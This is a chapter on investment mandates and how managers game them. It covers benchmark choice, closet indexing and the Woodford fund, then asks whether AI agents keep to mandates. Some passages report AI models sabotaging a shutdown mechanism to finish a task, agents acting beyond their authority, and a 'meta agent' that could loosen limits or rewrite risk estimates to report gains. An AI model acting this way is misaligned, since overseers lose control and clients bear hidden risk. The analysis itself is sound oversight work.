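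The extra freedom raises returns, but it makes the manager's effort harder to reward. In He and Xiong's model, a narrow mandate is better if research takes enough effort from the manager or the outside opportunities are only modest. The employer can't see the holdings, so it enforces the mandate through tracking error and pays no bonus to a manager who makes money while the designated market falls. Such a gain suggests that the manager was investing somewhere else, though withholding the bonus looks perverse after a good year.

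The case for narrow mandates is stronger if the manager can buy assets that usually pay a little and occasionally lose a great deal. The manager collects bonuses in the good years and can't repay the client after a large loss, so these assets are tempting even when they are bad investments. To remove the temptation, the employer has to pay the manager something even for poor results when the designated market did badly. This makes broad mandates so expensive that, in the model, only exceptionally talented managers should have them.

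Mandates that are sensible for each client can still harm the market as a whole. When a rating agency downgraded the British telecoms company Marconi to junk in September 2001, its 2005 bonds fell from 94 cents on the dollar to 36 in a day, according to Capon. Many managers with investment-grade mandates had to sell, and others with the same mandates couldn't buy, however cheap the bonds became. The economists He and Xiong call this capital immobility. Specialists who notice a bargain outside their own market can't move money to it, so their clients, who know less and act later, have to decide whether to.

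### Do restricted funds earn less?

Almazan, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Why constrain your mutual fund manager?*, studied the investment restrictions of US equity mutual funds from 1994 to 2000. About 70% of the funds barred short selling. Restrictions were more common at funds with a higher proportion of company insiders on the board, which suggests that funds use written limits partly as a substitute for independent supervision. Restrictions were also more common at funds run by more experienced managers or by teams, and at funds that didn't belong to a large fund company.

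Funds with many restrictions and funds with few had similar risk-adjusted returns. We would expect this if each fund chose the limits that suited its manager and board, so it doesn't show that limits have no effect on returns. Removing them from a badly supervised fund might still do harm. The transfer coefficient suggests that limits may also make little difference because a typical mutual fund manager may have little forecasting skill for them to hinder. The finding about experience seems to conflict with He and Xiong's prediction that abler managers get more freedom, although long experience doesn't necessarily mean greater ability.

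### When to widen the mandate

In Laussel and Long's model, two kinds of uncertainty have opposite effects on how much discretion a principal should grant. She should grant more when she is less sure what circumstances will require, because the agent's information is then worth more, and less when she is less sure of the agent's preferences. A new and unpredictable market is therefore a reason for a client to give more discretion to a manager she knows well, but not necessarily to one she has just hired.

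A good record is weak evidence for giving a manager more freedom, especially if the manager has been working under tight limits. At a transfer coefficient of 0.3, the client in the earlier example would wait 178 years for proof. She can learn about bias much faster by watching how often the manager hits a limit. In the simple model with a cap of 70%, a manager with no bias hits the cap in 30% of decisions, one with a bias of 0.1 in 40%, and one with a bias of 0.3 in 60%. After 100 independent decisions, the standard error is about five percentage points, so she could distinguish the last two quite reliably. The test assumes that she knows how often a high equity share is right, and that the manager isn't holding back to win a wider mandate.

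She also doesn't have to widen every limit at once. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), which concerns delegation to AI systems, finds that delegating every decision is rational only if the agent's values are almost perfectly aligned with the principal's. Delegating particular kinds of decision can be rational with only moderate alignment, if the agent has enough knowledge or abilities that the principal lacks. The business owner might let her manager choose freely among government bonds, where there is little to gain from a bias towards risk, and keep the 70% cap on equities.

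## How can a manager obey a mandate and defeat its purpose?

A manager can respect every written limit in a mandate and still overcharge the client, take risks she would have refused or leave her unable to get her money back. Most known ways of doing this exploit the figures that clients use to judge managers. Mutual funds, which pool money from the public, have to publish their results, so much of the evidence comes from them.

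### An easy benchmark

A mutual fund names its own benchmark in its prospectus, so the manager can pick one that is easy to beat. Sensoy (2009), in *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry*, found that almost a third of actively managed, diversified US equity funds named a benchmark that didn't match their style. A fund might buy shares in small companies, for example, but compare itself with an index of larger ones. Funds that beat their named benchmark attracted more money, even after Sensoy controlled for measures that fitted their style better.

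Even indexes of the same kind of company can have very different returns. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, an investment website, the Russell 2000 index of small US companies returned 9.5% a year from 1994 to 2021, while the S&P SmallCap 600 returned 11.1%. A fund that earned 10.5% a year would have beaten the Russell index by one percentage point and trailed the S&P index by 0.6 points. Sensoy concludes that the pattern is consistent with funds choosing benchmarks to attract money, though some mismatches may be unintentional, since a fund's style can drift after it names a benchmark.

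A fund can also change its benchmark after a bad run. US rules let it compare its past returns with the new index, even for years when it used the old one. Suppose a fund has earned 8% a year for five years while its benchmark earned 10%. If it switches to an index that earned 7%, its record changes from two points a year behind its benchmark to one point ahead. Mullally and Rossi (2025), in *Moving the Goalposts?*, collected benchmark changes from prospectuses and found that funds tended to add indexes with lower past returns and drop those with higher ones. Funds with high fees, poor performance or departing investors were more likely to do this, and they attracted more money afterwards.

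In *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, Mullally and Rossi propose requiring funds to compare past returns only with the benchmark they cited at the time. A fund could still change its benchmark for the future. The business owner already has this protection, because only she can amend her mandate. She is more exposed at the start, when the manager may suggest the benchmark. She could ask which index most resembles the portfolio the manager intends to hold.

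### Active fees for an index portfolio

A manager can also accept a fair benchmark and then copy most of it while charging for active management, a practice called closet indexing. This breaks no limit, and it protects the manager's job because a portfolio that barely differs from its benchmark is unlikely to trail it by much.

Cremers and Petajisto (2009), in *How Active Is Your Fund Manager?*, introduced a measure that helps expose it. Active share is half the sum of the absolute differences between each security's weight in the portfolio and its weight in the benchmark:

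active share = ½ Σ |*w*<sub>portfolio</sub> − *w*<sub>benchmark</sub>|

A perfect copy of the benchmark has an active share of zero, and a portfolio that shares no holdings with it has an active share of 100% if it doesn't borrow or sell short. Cremers and Petajisto treated an active fund that scored below 60% as a possible closet indexer. Petajisto later estimated that such funds held about a third of the assets in US equity funds in 2009.

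Suppose a fund has an active share of 30% and charges 1% a year, while an index fund charges 0.1%. The active fund has to earn an extra 0.9 points a year before fees to match the index fund. Only 30% of its portfolio differs from the index, so the shares it has overweighted must beat the ones it has underweighted by 0.9/0.3, or three points a year, which few managers can do reliably.

Cremers and Petajisto also found that funds with the highest active share beat their benchmarks after costs. Frazzini, Friedman and Pomorski (2016), who worked for the investment firm AQR, disputed this in *Deactivating Active Share*. They found that funds with high active share mostly followed small-company benchmarks, and the advantage largely disappeared among funds with the same benchmark. So a high active share isn't good evidence of skill, but a low one can still show that a client is paying too much.

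Regulators later looked for closet indexers themselves. In 2016 the European Securities and Markets Authority reported that between 5% and 15% of the EU equity funds it had screened might be closet indexers, depending on the thresholds. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined 84 suspected funds, made 64 of them change their marketing, and reported in 2018 that firms had agreed to pay about £34 million in compensation. In 2019 it fined a Henderson fund company £1.9 million. Henderson had cut back active management in two funds in 2011 and told most of the institutional investors, but more than 4,500 retail investors kept paying the old fees for years. In 2020 Norway's Supreme Court ordered the bank DNB to compensate about 180,000 investors who had paid for active management they didn't get.

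### Gambling to catch up

Investors move a lot of money into funds that finish the year near the top of the rankings, but are slower to leave those near the bottom. Fund companies charge fees on all the money they manage, so they can gain more from an excellent year than they lose from a terrible one. This gives a manager who is behind in September a reason to take more risk.

Suppose the manager is four percentage points behind the benchmark with three months left. A tracking error of 4% a year is 2% over a quarter, so if returns are normally distributed and the manager has no particular skill, the chance of catching up is about 2%. Doubling the tracking error raises that chance to about 16%. It also raises the chance of finishing at least eight points behind by the same amount, but the client bears most of that loss.

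*Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) looked for this behaviour in 334 US growth funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year raised their volatility more than funds that were ahead. *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1997) estimated how performance affected the flow of new money into funds, then compared the funds' holdings in September and December. Funds tended to change their risk in the direction that would bring in more money.

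Later work only partly upheld this. *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) repeated the 1996 test using daily instead of monthly returns, and the effect disappeared. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) found that trailing managers raised risk in good years for the market, when their jobs were fairly safe, and reduced it in bad years, when they were more likely to be fired. Huang, Sialm and Zhang (2011) found that funds that raised their risk later performed worse than funds that kept it stable. The incentive is real and some managers respond to it, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that trailing managers raise risk late in the year.

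A client can catch this kind of gamble by measuring risk over short periods. If tracking error is 4% for three quarters and 8% in the last, the figure for the whole year is only 5.3%, which might not attract attention. Daily returns from the last quarter would reveal the increase. US law requires any performance fee that a mutual fund pays its manager to fall after poor results as much as it rises after good ones, but this doesn't change how investors respond to the rankings.

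### A good record without skill

Measuring volatility doesn't reveal a risk that stays out of the manager's returns until it causes a disaster. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows how a manager with no skill can use this kind of risk to produce an excellent record.

Suppose a manager has $1,000,000 and sells options that pay out a total of $1,111,111 if share prices fall below a certain level by the end of the year. The chance of this is 10%, so a fair price for the options is $111,111, ignoring interest. In nine years out of ten the buyers get nothing and the portfolio gains 11.1%. In the tenth, the manager owes the buyers the entire portfolio. The expected gain is zero:

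0.9 × 11.1% − 0.1 × 100% ≈ 0

The chance of five good years in a row is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, so if 100 managers did this independently, about 59 would have a perfect five-year record. The usual statistical test would be useless, because returns that never vary would look like conclusive evidence of skill.

If the manager takes 20% of each year's gain, the client's wealth shrinks by an average of 2% a year. On average, she loses about $96,000 of her $1,000,000 over five years, all of it in fees. She probably won't notice, because in the most likely outcome she has $1,530,000 and is happy enough with the manager to recommend him.

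She could change the fee instead, for example by paying nothing for five years and then $100,000 if every year was good. A manager making these bets would still collect the fee 59% of the time, for an expected $59,000. She could also demand a deposit that the manager forfeits after a failure. To cancel the expected fee, the deposit must be about $144,000, since a 41% chance of losing $144,000 costs $59,000 on average. The deposit would have to stay in a safe account, or it might not be there when she needed it.

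A manager who really can earn 11.1% every year would collect the $100,000 fee for certain, but would have to leave $144,000 in the safe account for five years. Invested at 11.1% a year, that money would have grown by 69%, or $100,000, so the deposit costs the skilled manager exactly as much as the fee pays. This is true for any probability *p* of an unbroken record. For a fee *F*, the deposit that deters the unskilled manager is *Fp*/(1 − *p*), and the return the skilled manager gives up on each dollar is (1 − *p*)/*p*. Their product is *F*.

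Foster and Young conclude that no fee based only on past returns can attract skilled managers and keep out unskilled ones. Their result assumes that managers care only about their average gain and that the skilled manager has money to invest elsewhere at the same return. In practice, the prospect of disgrace will deter some unskilled managers. But postponing bonuses or taking them back after losses doesn't solve the problem, because more than half of the unskilled managers in this example have no losses in the five years.

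A client could find the options on the first day if the custodian sent her the holdings directly. Managers might falsify them, as at Structured Alpha. She could also use the mandate to ban selling options, but a determined manager can build a similar bet from ordinary shares by borrowing to buy more each time the price falls. The holdings at the end of a quarter might then look normal, so she would also need to see the trades and understand the strategy. Skilled managers may resist this, because anyone who knows their strategy can copy it.

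### The Woodford fund

Neil Woodford was one of Britain's best-known fund managers when he launched the Woodford Equity Income Fund in 2014. By May 2017 it was worth more than £10 billion. Investors, many of them ordinary savers, had the right to withdraw their money within four business days. The rules for this type of fund limited unlisted shares, which can take months to sell, to 10% of its holdings, partly to make such withdrawals possible. The FCA's *Decision Notice* (2025) sets out how the fund came to hold far more than 10% in assets it could not readily sell. Woodford is challenging the decision.

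By the end of November 2017, unlisted shares made up 9.82% of the fund. Woodford's firm had promised more money to several unlisted companies. It told four of them that it could provide the money only if the fund's shares in them became listed. All four then listed shares on the International Stock Exchange in Guernsey, the first in December 2017 and the last in March 2019.

The listed shares no longer counted towards the 10% limit, but they were no easier to sell. In three of the four companies, the fund owned all the shares that were listed. Before the fund was suspended, the only recorded trade in any of them was its purchase of shares from another fund that Woodford's firm managed. The fund also put about £65 million into two of the companies and £18 million into a company that listed on a small English exchange. Between May 2017 and May 2019, holdings whose value had to be estimated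 because they had no usable market price rose from 8.8% of the fund to 21.5%.

A second limit failed in a different way. Link Fund Solutions, the separate company responsible for overseeing the fund, sorted its holdings into four categories according to how long they would take to sell. No more than 70% was supposed to be in the two slowest, which covered anything that would take over 30 days. The estimate for each holding was roughly

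days to sell = shares held / (average daily trading × participation rate)

The participation rate is the proportion of normal daily trading that the fund could account for without moving the price much. Link set it at 100%, as if the fund could sell as many shares each day as the whole market usually traded. At that rate, a fund with 10 million shares in a company that trades 500,000 a day on average would need 20 days to sell them. At 20%, a rate Woodford's firm had used for another measure, it would need 100 days.

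The fund went over the 70% limit in September 2018. Woodford had complained that the limits were forcing him into poor investment decisions, and his firm pressed Link to change the method. Link refused at first, then agreed to count trading on more exchanges and over a longer period. When the new method took effect in October, the proportion of the fund in the two slowest categories fell from 75.64% to 65.64%, although its holdings hadn't changed.

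Woodford had a reasonable objection to the method, which put an entire holding in a slow category even if the fund could sell much of it within days. But the FCA found that he challenged the measures only when they restricted his strategy and never asked whether they were too lenient.

Meanwhile investors were leaving, and Woodford paid them mainly by selling the shares that were easiest to sell. If hard-to-sell assets make up 60% of a fund, for example, and the fund pays out a fifth of its value by selling only other assets, the hard-to-sell share rises to 75%. In April 2019 the firm told a large investor that, as long as the fund stayed within its limits, it was "not actively seeking to improve liquidity". On 31 May, Kent County Council asked to withdraw its whole £237 million holding. Link suspended the fund on 3 June, when, according to the FCA, the fund could have sold only 8% of its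 investments within seven days. In October, Link decided to wind it up. The fund had been worth about £3.6 billion just before the suspension, and by July 2025 investors had received about £2.56 billion.

The FCA's central criticism is that Woodford treated the limits as the full extent of his responsibility for liquidity. His firm's contract also required it to keep considering whether the portfolio was liquid enough for the fund's needs. In its 2025 decision, the FCA fined him £5.9 million and his firm £40 million, and banned him from senior roles and from managing funds for retail investors. Both referred the case to the Upper Tribunal, so the findings remain provisional. Mishcon de Reya's *Sharing views or providing regulated investment advice?* (2026), a law firm's update from late August, described the decisions as still subject to the tribunal's hearing. The case against Link is over,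 and CMS's *FCA* reports that the regulator ordered it to pay up to £298 million. The resulting redress scheme was worth £230 million.

### What the cases share

In each of these cases, the client wanted something hard to measure and used a measurable stand-in for it. Woodford's investors wanted to be able to withdraw their money, but the rule counted unlisted shares. Clients who want skill look at returns above a benchmark. Doing well on the stand-in brought the manager fees, new money or permission to continue a favoured strategy, so the manager had a reason to improve it even when that did nothing for the client. Some AI researchers worry about a similar problem in systems that learn to seek reward instead of doing what their developers wanted.

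The manager doesn't have to be dishonest to do this. In March 2019, with withdrawals continuing, Woodford told his board that he had "never been more right" about a strategy. He may well have believed that his investors would benefit if the limits didn't constrain him. A stricter limit might not have protected them. A 5% cap on unlisted shares, for example, would have given his firm a reason to ask for the Guernsey listings sooner.

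## What does the law require when the manager is software?

When software chooses the investments, regulators treat the firm that runs it as the manager and hold that firm to a human manager's duties. The most familiar examples are robo-advisers, automated services that manage portfolios through a website or app, usually under discretionary mandates and often without the client speaking to anyone.

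### From questionnaire to portfolio

SEC staff described these services in February 2017 guidance, which the law firm Morgan Lewis reprinted in *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017). The client answers online questions about her age, income and financial goals, and some services also ask about her investment horizon, risk tolerance and living expenses. An algorithm uses her answers to create a portfolio, invests her money and later rebalances the portfolio.

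The method can be simple. Suppose a client invests $20,000 and says she couldn't accept losing more than 25%. If the software assumes that share prices might halve while bonds hold their value, it can put at most 25/50, or half, of her money in shares. It buys $10,000 of share funds and $10,000 of bond funds. If shares then rise by 30%, they make up $13,000 of $23,000, or about 57%. A program that allows a drift of five percentage points would now sell $1,500 of shares to get back to half, without anyone at the firm having to look at her account.

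The questionnaire replaces both the client interview and much of the IPS, so the software can't account for anything the questionnaire leaves out, such as a house the client plans to buy soon. SEC staff noticed that some questionnaires gave clients no room to explain their answers and that some services gave employees no way to ask follow-up questions. The staff suggested that firms flag contradictory answers and warn clients who pick a portfolio that doesn't match their stated goals.

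The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gives more detail in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023). It tells firms not to bundle several questions into one, not to steer answers through the layout, and generally not to let clients skip questions about their finances. It also considers tools unfit for purpose if they sort clients into broad types, a test that many of the human advisers in the Canadian study would have failed.

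A firm can't pass its responsibility to the software or back to the client. Under Article 54 of the European Commission's delegated regulation, the firm's responsibility for assessing suitability "shall not be reduced by the use of an electronic system". ESMA adds that firms shouldn't ask clients to confirm that a portfolio suits them. The SEC's staff wrote that robo-advisers owe the same fiduciary duties as other registered advisers. Otherwise, a firm could escape the suitability duty by automating the assessment, and the client would have to rely on code she can't inspect.

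Automation does change the work needed to meet these duties. An algorithm's designers make most of the important choices before it has any clients, rather than trade by trade as a human manager does. ESMA therefore expects firms to document how the algorithm decides, test it, record every change, block unauthorised access and have a way to suspend the service if an error could lead to unsuitable advice. SEC staff suggested that firms also tell clients when an employee might override the algorithm and when a change to the code may materially affect their portfolios. EU firms must make every effort to follow ESMA's guidelines. The SEC staff's suggestions are not binding, but the SEC has brought enforcement cases against firms that neglected such precautions.

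### An error that the firm concealed

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions using a computer model that made decisions with little human involvement. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) describes the model's three components. One identified attractive companies, another estimated risk, and an optimiser balanced attractiveness against risk to produce a proposed portfolio. In April 2007 two programmers made a units error when they linked a new version of the risk component to the optimiser. Some risk figures arrived as percentages and others as decimals, and the optimiser did not convert the decimals.

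An invented example shows why this mattered. Suppose a portfolio holds equal amounts of 100 companies in one industry. Each company has a risk of its own of 30% a year, independent of the others, and the industry as a whole has a risk of 20%. Spreading the money over 100 companies reduces the first kind of risk to 30%/√100, or 3%, but does nothing about the second. The portfolio's true risk is

√(3² + 20²) ≈ 20.2%

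If the 20% arrives as 0.20 and the optimiser reads it as 0.20%, the calculation becomes

√(3² + 0.2²) ≈ 3.0%

A dangerously concentrated portfolio now looks safe. AXA Rosenberg's clients did complain that they had too much money in certain industries.

An employee found the error in June 2009 and wanted to fix it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the co-founder who had created the model, told staff to keep quiet and wait for the next version. In September the investment committee approved the correction, although some of its members didn't know they were correcting an error. In October Rosenberg told the board he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. An employee told the chief executive about the error in November. The firm told the SEC in March 2010, after learning that inspectors were coming, and told clients in April. Until then it had blamed poor results partly on market volatility.

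The error affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million. According to the SEC (2011), the firm agreed to repay that sum and pay a $25 million penalty, and Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry. Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011) reports a further settlement that November. The SEC's *AXA Rosenberg* calls the agency's enforcement actions the first to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model.

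The SEC objected mainly to the concealment and delay, though it also found that nobody independent had checked the programmers' code. The firm already required employees to tell one of three top executives about any breakdown in risk controls that cost $25,000 or more, and this one cost over 8,000 times as much. But only a small, informal group led by Rosenberg had full access to the code, and none of its members had compliance duties. The secret became hard to keep partly because a separate team in London, which reported to the chief investment officer, had started testing the model after clients complained. A reporting rule is much more likely to work if someone outside the developers' chain of command can examine the software.

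### Cash that earned money for the firm

In Charles Schwab's case, the robo-adviser's software did what the firm intended. Schwab charged no advisory fee but kept part of each portfolio in cash. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab moved the cash to its affiliated bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. It told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. Its own analyses showed that, in most market conditions, the cash would lower clients' returns without lowering their risk.

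Suppose a client has $50,000 in such an account, with 10% in cash. If the bank lends her $5,000 at 3% and pays her 0.5%, it keeps $125 a year, equivalent to a 0.25% fee on the whole account. If that cash would have earned 5% invested like the rest of the portfolio, she gives up $225 a year. Neither figure would appear on her statement as a fee.

Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed in June 2022 to pay clients $187 million over disclosures made between 2015 and 2018, without admitting or denying the findings. This was about $52 million in profits and interest plus a $135 million penalty. Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* (2022) quotes a statement in which Schwab said it was proud to let investors avoid an advisory fee in return for holding some cash. That might be a fair bargain for a client who understood it, but the SEC charged that Schwab hadn't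 disclosed the cost.

Testing the code for errors wouldn't have revealed this conflict, and a portfolio with too much cash can stay within every risk limit. To find it, a reviewer would have had to ask who set the cash level, what alternatives they considered and how the firm made money from the choice. The same questions apply to an AI agent whose provider earns more from some of the agent's actions than from others.

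In 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule, which Palkowski explains would have required firms to eliminate or neutralise any conflict in which their predictive software put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so full disclosure and informed consent are still enough.

### Changes that nobody approved

Two Sigma, an investment firm that manages more than $60 billion, also relies on computer models. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) charged it with breaching its fiduciary duties by failing to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in those models. The firm agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, partly for a separate violation of whistleblower rules, and had voluntarily repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025) reports that employees noticed the weaknesses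 four years before the firm addressed them and that Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

A later complaint alleges that one employee exploited the firm's weak control over changes to its models. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) accuses Jian Wu of secretly altering at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu allegedly made them copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, presented them as original, and gained millions of dollars in incentive pay. Federal prosecutors announced criminal charges on the same day.

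Copied forecasts can make a firm take more risk than it realises. Suppose a firm gives each of two models enough money to produce a tracking error of two percentage points. If their results are independent, the combined tracking error is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. If the second model copies the first without the firm's knowledge, the combined tracking error is four points, about 41% more than the firm planned, and the second model adds no new information.

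A mandate that limits what a model may trade also has to control who can rewrite the model. For an AI agent, these controls have to cover more, because its behaviour may depend on its instructions, its stored notes, the tools it can use and an underlying model that an outside developer may replace. A change to any of these could make earlier tests a poor guide to the agent's future behaviour. If the agent can edit its own instructions, it can change its behaviour without anyone at the firm changing the code.

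### Agents that act without approval

Investment firms have adopted AI quickly, but much of it still assists people. Institutional Investor's *Agents on the Org Chart* (2026) cites a survey of 131 asset managers by the consultancy Mercer, in which 55% had built AI into the investment process of at least one strategy and 27% were running trials. These figures cover AI of any kind, not only agents. The article describes one manager who boasted of replacing his staff with three AI agents, two for analysis and one to combine the results.

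Regulators have mostly restated existing duties. Venable's *Artificial Intelligence in Investment Management*, a law firm's overview, reports that ESMA said in 2024 that financial institutions must take full responsibility for what their AI systems do. According to Brown's *AI and trusteeship* (2025), the UK's FCA said in September 2025 that it wants firms to use AI, but it still holds senior managers accountable under its existing regime. The staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, said in December 2024 that existing duties apply whether a firm builds its AI or buys it. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warns specifically that AI agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority their users meant to give them.

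Holding the firm responsible gives clients someone to complain to, but the firm can carry out its duties only if it can control the agent. ESMA's guideline on suspending a faulty algorithm, for example, works only if the software stops. Institutional Investor cites an experiment with over 100,000 trials in which several AI models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, up to 97% of the time in some settings. A firm would be safer if it could revoke the agent's access to the trading account through a system the agent can't alter.

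The law is less clear when a broker lets an AI agent trade a customer's account. If the broker supplies an agent that chooses the securities, the broker is probably exercising discretion, and FINRA's rule on discretionary accounts should apply. But the rule requires named individuals and approval of each order, which is hard to apply to an AI agent because it isn't an individual and might place hundreds of orders a day.

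If the customer connects an agent she obtained elsewhere, the broker may only be executing her orders, not choosing her investments. She may then have nobody with a duty to make sure the investments suit her. She might think she has hired a manager when, in law, she is trading for herself with the help of a program. Her protection would depend largely on the permissions she gives the agent. For instance, she could let it trade only in a separate account that holds no more than she can afford to lose, and not let it borrow or transfer money out.

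### Can a trustee delegate to software?

Palkowski argues that a trustee could delegate investment decisions to an AI agent under section 9 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, which permits such delegation and leaves "agent" undefined. A search of federal and state law found no provision that categorically bars AI from this role. In the cases Palkowski discusses, courts have asked how carefully the trustee delegated rather than what sort of agent the trustee chose.

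On this reading, a trustee would have to investigate an AI system's record, data, risk controls and conflicts of interest before using it. The trustee would then write down which decisions the system may make, which assets it may use, and its risk and liquidity limits, while keeping control of material decisions such as a change of objectives. Afterwards, the trustee would review both the system's results and any changes to the model. Palkowski admits that opaque systems may make it harder to prove the selection was prudent.

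The silence of the Act and the courts is weaker support for delegating to software than it seems. Judges in cases about human advisers and investment firms had no reason to consider whether a delegate must be a person or a company. Section 9 also imposes a duty of care on the delegate, as Palkowski acknowledges, and an agent that accepts a delegation submits to the jurisdiction of the state's courts. Software can follow instructions carefully, but it can't owe a legal duty, appear as a defendant or pay damages.

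A trustee who delegates properly is no longer responsible for the agent's investment decisions. Suppose the business owner's sister, as trustee of the $1,000,000 left to the son, takes proper care in hiring a human manager, who then carelessly loses $300,000. The son can't recover the money from her, but the manager owed the trust a duty of care and may have to compensate it. If she had delegated to an AI agent that made the same mistake, she could also be free of responsibility, and there would be no manager to compensate the trust.

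A court would have reason to avoid that result. It could treat the company that supplies the AI as the agent, which works well for a robo-adviser because the company is a registered adviser and has agreed to manage the money. It works less well if the aunt connects a general-purpose AI agent to a brokerage account, since the developer may not have agreed to act for the trust. The court could instead treat the AI as a tool and the decisions as the aunt's own. Palkowski comes close to this view by calling AI a "delegated tool" for which the trustee remains responsible. But if the AI is only a tool, the trustee can't also expect the release from liability that comes with delegating to an agent. Palkowski makes a good case that section 9 doesn't forbid trustees to use AI, but a much weaker one that AI can replace a manager who owes the trust a duty.

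Brown takes a stricter view under English law, arguing that AI may do operational work, such as keeping records, analysing markets or calculating what each beneficiary is due, but that people must make the discretionary decisions. The Trustee Act 2000 allows trustees to appoint agents, including agents to manage assets, but Brown argues that the law assumes those agents are legal persons who can bear responsibility. Brown is answering scholars who would give AI a much larger role. Anselmo Reyes, for example, suggests that AI could become an acceptable trustee with human "protectors" to assist it, and Aleksei Gudkov describes AI as a "quasi-person" that could enter into fiduciary relationships.

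The argument from legal personality is strong, and it doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. Brown's argument that AI lacks the judgment for a trustee's harder decisions is less convincing. One of his examples is a 1987 case in which a beneficiary entitled to 46/80ths of a company's shares asked to receive them directly. The court had the shares sold instead, because a controlling stake was worth more than 46/80ths of the total and the other beneficiaries would have lost out. Brown says such decisions are beyond current AI but doesn't test the claim, and the extra value of a controlling stake is a standard consideration in valuing companies.

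Many trustees will instead hire a human manager who uses AI. Tracz (2026), in *AI and the Prudent Investor Rule*, argues that reasonable care then includes knowing how the manager uses the AI. The aunt might ask whether the AI only does research or also places trades, and who checks its work. The manager would still owe the trust a duty of care, however the trades were chosen.

Legislatures could also assign responsibility without treating software as a person. Brown notes that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts responsibility for accidents that happen while a vehicle is driving itself from drivers to insurers, software developers and manufacturers. A similar statute for trusts could make the supplier of an AI agent answer for the agent's investment decisions. Without one, a trustee who wants an AI agent to manage the money would do better to appoint a firm that runs the agent and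 accepts the delegate's duty in writing.

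## Do AI agents keep to investment mandates?

Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026), in *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, use an investment policy statement to govern 44 AI agents. People write the statement, and the agents do the rest of the work up to a recommended portfolio and a memo for the investment committee. All three authors have a commercial interest in the idea. They co-founded the firm Altbridge, and Ang also co-founded another firm, Tau Balance.

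The agents divide the work much as the staff of a large investment firm would, and ordinary code does the arithmetic. One agent assesses the economy and others forecast the return on each asset class. Another 21 use different methods to propose portfolios, then review and vote on each other's proposals. A "chief risk officer" agent checks every proposal against the IPS, and a "chief investment officer" agent combines the proposals into a recommendation.

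The IPS has three layers: the permitted assets, the objective and a limit on active risk. Ang and colleagues treat some of its bounds as hard limits and the rest as soft targets. The table compares each bound with the result of a March 2026 run. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low, calculated here by applying the recommended weights to market history since 1996.

| Layer | Bound | Hard or soft | Result |
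|---|---|---|---|
| Investment universe | 18 liquid asset classes | Hard | Kept |
| Objective | Return 3 to 4 points above inflation | Soft | 6.87% before inflation |
| Objective | Volatility of 8% to 12% a year | Soft | 7.54%, missed |
| Objective | Maximum drawdown of 25% | Soft | 25.6%, missed |
| Active risk budget | Tracking error of at most 6% against a 60/40 benchmark | Hard | 2.41%, kept |

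The risk officer agent flagged the low volatility, and the investment officer agent accepted it because the economy seemed late in its cycle. The memo gives the committee this explanation. For the drawdown, Ang and colleagues write only that the memo would cover a miss of this type.

The portfolio took too little risk as measured by volatility and too much as measured by drawdown. If the agents had scaled up its risky holdings to reach 8% volatility, the drawdown would have grown to about 27%. If the limits on volatility and drawdown had both been hard, the agents would have had to find a different mix of assets or recommend nothing.

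The run is weaker evidence about the hard limits, because they were so loose. With the 16% equity-minus-bond volatility used in earlier examples, a 6% tracking error would let equities range from about 22% to 98% of the portfolio. The agents chose 45%, so the run doesn't show whether they would respect a limit that ruled out the portfolio they preferred. It is also a single run, and the same agents might recommend something else in another.

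Ang and colleagues think the risk most likely to concern a chief investment officer is that agents built on the same language model will make the same mistakes. Then 21 proposals and a risk review might amount to one opinion. Western Asset's compliance checks failed in a similar way, because they all relied on one wrong database entry. Using several different models would help, as would enforcing the hard limits with ordinary code.

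### The agent that rewrites the others

Ang and colleagues also describe a "meta agent" that compares past forecasts with actual returns over a rolling three-year window, then rewrites the other agents' instructions and code. A person must approve any change above a set threshold of importance. The meta agent can make smaller changes by itself, and the system logs them all.

The meta agent is not allowed to edit the IPS or the instructions for complying with it. Its job is to improve results, and loosening a limit can be the easiest way to do that. If it could raise the tracking-error limit from 6% to 8%, it might record the extra return as an improvement in forecasting when the client had only taken more risk. For the same reason, human managers can't amend their own mandates.

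The 6% limit in the IPS applies to expected tracking error, which depends on estimates of how asset prices move together. An agent that could rewrite those estimates could loosen the limit without changing the IPS, much as Woodford's fund came back within its liquidity limit after a change in how its liquidity was measured. The estimates therefore need the same protection as the text of the IPS.

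The three-year window is another weakness, because returns over three years depend heavily on luck. The meta agent may often rewrite a sound method after a bad spell, like the pension funds that dismissed managers shortly before the managers' returns recovered. Ang and colleagues accept that it will take a long time to find out whether the rewriting helps.

### Limits the model can see

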